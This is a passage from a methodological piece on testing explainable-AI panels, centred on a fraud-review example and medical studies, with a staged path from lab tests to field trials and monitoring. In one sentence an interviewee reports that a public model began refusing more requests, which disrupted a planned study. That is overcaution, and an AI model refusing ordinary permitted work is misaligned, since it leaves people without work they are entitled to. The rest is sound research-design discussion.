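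The 4.4 points include the benefit of the predictions themselves. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, apparently this one, in which people did 1.5 points better with explanations than with AI predictions alone. They suggest that also seeing biased explanations may have reduced participants' trust and made the benefit smaller. That is possible, but people at work may also meet biased predictions, so an experiment that includes some is arguably more useful. This experiment had to be a simulation, because showing doctors deliberately biased advice about real patients would be unethical.

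Other simulations have given mixed or incomplete results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, even though the heat maps came last, when the neurosurgeons had had the most practice. The 2018 trial by Lundberg's team was also a simulation, because the anaesthetists worked from recorded operations, and it had no prediction-only condition.

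*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice, right or wrong, would have done well in this study.

These gaps are common in medicine. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* covers 42 evaluations published from 2018 to 2023. In 24, professionals only gave opinions on the explanations or did another proxy task; the other 18 involved decisions about patients' data. No team preregistered its study. Fourteen evaluations compared professionals using AI with explanations to professionals working alone, as Lundberg's team did. Only two in the survey's breakdown of results compared AI with and without explanations.

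There is much more evidence that AI itself can help clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working with AI to people working alone. Explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

None of the experiments described here randomly varied explanations in live work. The month-long money-mule trial took place in a real workplace, but it compared a whole new system with the old rules, so it could not isolate the effect of explanations. Live trials that do this seem to be very rare.

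### Efficacy and effectiveness

The experiments with professionals mostly measured *efficacy*, which Berman and colleagues define as how far an intervention produces the desired outcome in ideal experimental conditions. They contrast this with *effectiveness*, which is whether the intervention makes a difference when people use it in a particular setting. A fraud panel has efficacy if analysts make better decisions with it in a quiet test session, and it is effective if giving it to analysts reduces the merchant's losses.

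An experiment that measures only the decisions analysts make would miss some losses that can occur in a real workplace. Suppose the explanation panel prevents five errors in every 100 purchases when analysts read it. If they are so busy that they read it for only 40 of those purchases, it will prevent about two. The panel may also lengthen the queue. In the second fraud experiment, analysts' own time per purchase rose from about 38 seconds to 48 with SHAP, which would mean reviewing about a fifth fewer purchases an hour. Managers might then narrow the review band to keep up, and some frauds would go through without an analyst seeing them.

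A live trial could also show a benefit that a short experiment misses, because analysts get feedback at work and might learn from it how to use the panel. If a simulation gives disappointing results, it is therefore reasonable to repeat it with feedback and more practice before running a live trial, which costs much more.

The setting matters less for testing usability than for testing effectiveness. Berman and colleagues point out that a laboratory session can test usability well if the computer and data resemble those at work. But the same session can't test effectiveness well because it leaves out too much, including colleagues, managers and everything that happens after the user's decision.

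### A staged path to live use

Cheaper tests can eliminate most bad explanations, so starting with a live trial would be needlessly risky and expensive. The table shows one possible sequence of tests for the fraud panel. Before they see the results, the researcher and the merchant should put numbers on each condition for continuing.

| Stage | What happens | What justifies going on |
|---|---|---|
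| Computed checks | Researchers change the listed features and see whether the forest's score moves as the panel implies | The panel is faithful on ordinary purchases and gives similar lists when they repeat the calculation |
| Pilot | A few analysts try the panel and talk through what they see | They read it correctly, and the researchers have fixed any misunderstanding that could be costly |
| Laboratory study | Less expert participants use the score alone, a placebo panel or the real panel | The real panel improves decisions, including when the forest is wrong |
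| Simulation with professionals | Analysts review past purchases with the usual screen and time limits | Lost revenue falls by enough to pay for the panel, and analysts don't miss more fraud |
| Silent trial | The software produces panels for live purchases but hides them from analysts | Panels appear in time, and the forest is as accurate on live purchases as on past ones |
| Field trial | Chance decides which live purchases appear with the panel | Lost revenue falls over a period that includes busy weeks, without serious harm |
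| Monitoring | Analysts use the panel routinely, but a small random share of purchases still appears without it | The benefit lasts. If it disappears, the merchant returns to an earlier stage |

If the panel doesn't help beginners in the laboratory, it could still be worth testing in a small simulation with analysts, who may have the knowledge to use it. A failure with analysts is stronger evidence against the panel. The panel in the second fraud experiment didn't measurably reduce lost revenue, so a field trial isn't yet justified, although a larger simulation could be used to look for smaller benefits.

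Medical-device usability testing is a good model for the pilot and the simulation with professionals. During design, developers watch small groups of people use a device and fix the problems they find. Once the design is final, representative users work in realistic conditions on the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. Testers investigate the cause of each serious mistake instead of only calculating an average. On the fraud desk, a critical task might be rejecting an expensive fraud that the forest has scored too low. Passing this test shows that people can use the panel without dangerous errors, but not that they decide better with it than without it.

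A silent trial carries little risk for customers because analysts never see the new panels. It can reveal that a simulation relied on information that wasn't available at the time of purchase. For example, a record of the card's history might include a dispute added a week later. The forest and its explanations would then look better on past purchases than they could on live ones. A silent trial can't show whether the panels help analysts, so it can't replace a field trial.

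One advantage of a field trial is that analysts are already paid to make the decisions. To detect a rise from 49% to 55% in the share of frauds caught, the merchant would need about 1,080 frauds reviewed with the panel and the same number without, assuming independent decisions and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If 15% of purchases are fraudulent, analysts would have to review about 14,400 purchases, four times as many as in the whole second fraud experiment. Three analysts who each reviewed one purchase a minute would finish in 80 hours, or two working weeks. The merchant would then have to wait for cardholders to report the frauds that analysts had missed, and the trial would still have measured only three people.

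The medical reporting guideline DECIDE-AI, which covers early live tests of AI that supports clinical decisions, is a useful model for the start of a field trial. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four main concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the system) and preparation for larger trials, and reports that 151 experts helped develop it. *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research* dates it to May 2022, and the more recent *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* still assigns it to early live tests.

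*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe current practice, the intended users and how the system will fit into existing work. The checklist also suggests giving the number of users, as well as patients, in the abstract. In a fraud study, readers would then see immediately that 3,500 decisions came from three analysts.

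For larger trials, the same radiotherapy review points to two companion guidelines. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan, including the workflow and how staff will handle the system's inputs and outputs. CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including the skills users need and an analysis of errors. All three guidelines concern what researchers write down, so a team could follow them closely and still run a trial without a prediction-only condition.

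### When the AI and its users change during the study

A longer, more realistic study gives the AI and its users more time to change. Most of the experiments Paskov and colleagues discussed compared people with and without access to a language model, rather than testing explanations, but the same problems would affect a long trial of the fraud panel.

The AI itself may change. One interviewee had planned a study around publicly available models that could run code and install software. One of these models later began refusing more requests, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. If everyone gets an update at the same time, the groups remain comparable, but the result applies to a changing system. If some participants get the update earlier than others, the difference in timing can create a false difference between the groups.

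Before-and-after comparisons are especially vulnerable to other changes made at the same time. Suppose retraining the forest raises analysts' accuracy by four points and the panel raises it by one. If the merchant introduces both in the same month, the panel will seem to add five points. The merchant can avoid this error by randomly choosing, throughout the trial, which purchases appear with the panel. Both groups of purchases then get the new forest on the same day, and the difference between them stays at one point.

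Several interviewees wanted providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or at least to label each version clearly. A merchant can freeze its own forest, but may not want to for long, because fraudsters change their methods. If it updates the forest during a study, it should record the version behind every decision and analyse the periods before and after each update separately. An update can also change which features the panel lists, so analysts may have to relearn which explanations to trust.

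The standard of comparison can change too. An interviewee pointed out that programmers had code-completion tools before AI assistants arrived, so a benefit is relative to what people had before. If the merchant adds an AI summary to its usual screen halfway through the trial, the panel may seem to lose value because the summary contains much of the same information. The researcher should describe the usual screen in detail and report each group's performance as well as the difference between them. Otherwise, someone reading the study two years later won't know whether the panel would improve on the screen analysts have by then.

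People also get better at using AI. One interviewee expected complete novices to benefit little at first but thought they might do well after six months. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees dealt with this by measuring experience at the start, balancing it between groups or training everyone. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts a practice period and a performance review with each version of the screen, then counting only the decisions made after that. This design would answer the merchant's long-term question better than Amarasinghe and colleagues' own experiment did. The merchant should still look at the early decisions, because new analysts will keep joining and making beginners' mistakes.

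Participants in a live trial might use other AI tools, as they can in online studies. Interviewees suggested monitoring, blocking websites, providing restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty to people who admit after the study that they broke the rules. Paskov and colleagues add that bonuses for good performance can make cheating more tempting. But if the merchant normally allows chatbots, banning them would test the panel under conditions that differ from normal work, so it would be better to let everyone use them and record that use.

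Knowledge can also spread between colleagues. An analyst who learns from the panel that a certain kind of new account is usually harmless may tell a colleague who works without it, which would make the panel look less useful than it is. Putting the two groups on separate shifts or in separate offices reduces the problem, but the merchant then needs enough shifts or offices to compare.

The researcher can't hide the panel from the analysts using it, so their expectations may affect the result. But she can keep the people who determine the right answers from knowing which purchases had the panel, and she doesn't have to tell the analysts every hypothesis. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians knew that the study was about how AI might influence their decisions, but not that it was also about whether a patient's demographic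 background affected those decisions. Placebo panels are another way to control for expectations, but they should be used only in simulations. On live purchases, the merchant would be giving analysts information it knew to be useless, and the resulting mistakes could harm customers.

A gradual launch can make a field trial much cheaper. One of Paskov's interviewees observed that companies often can't give a new technology to everyone at once, so researchers can compare those who get it early with those who get it later. The comparison is fair only if the order is unrelated to how good people are at the job. A merchant that gave the panel to its best team first would probably overestimate the panel's value. If it has 12 teams, it could draw lots for the order and give the panel to two more teams each month. With only two teams, even a random order wouldn't separate the panel's effect from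 the differences between the teams.
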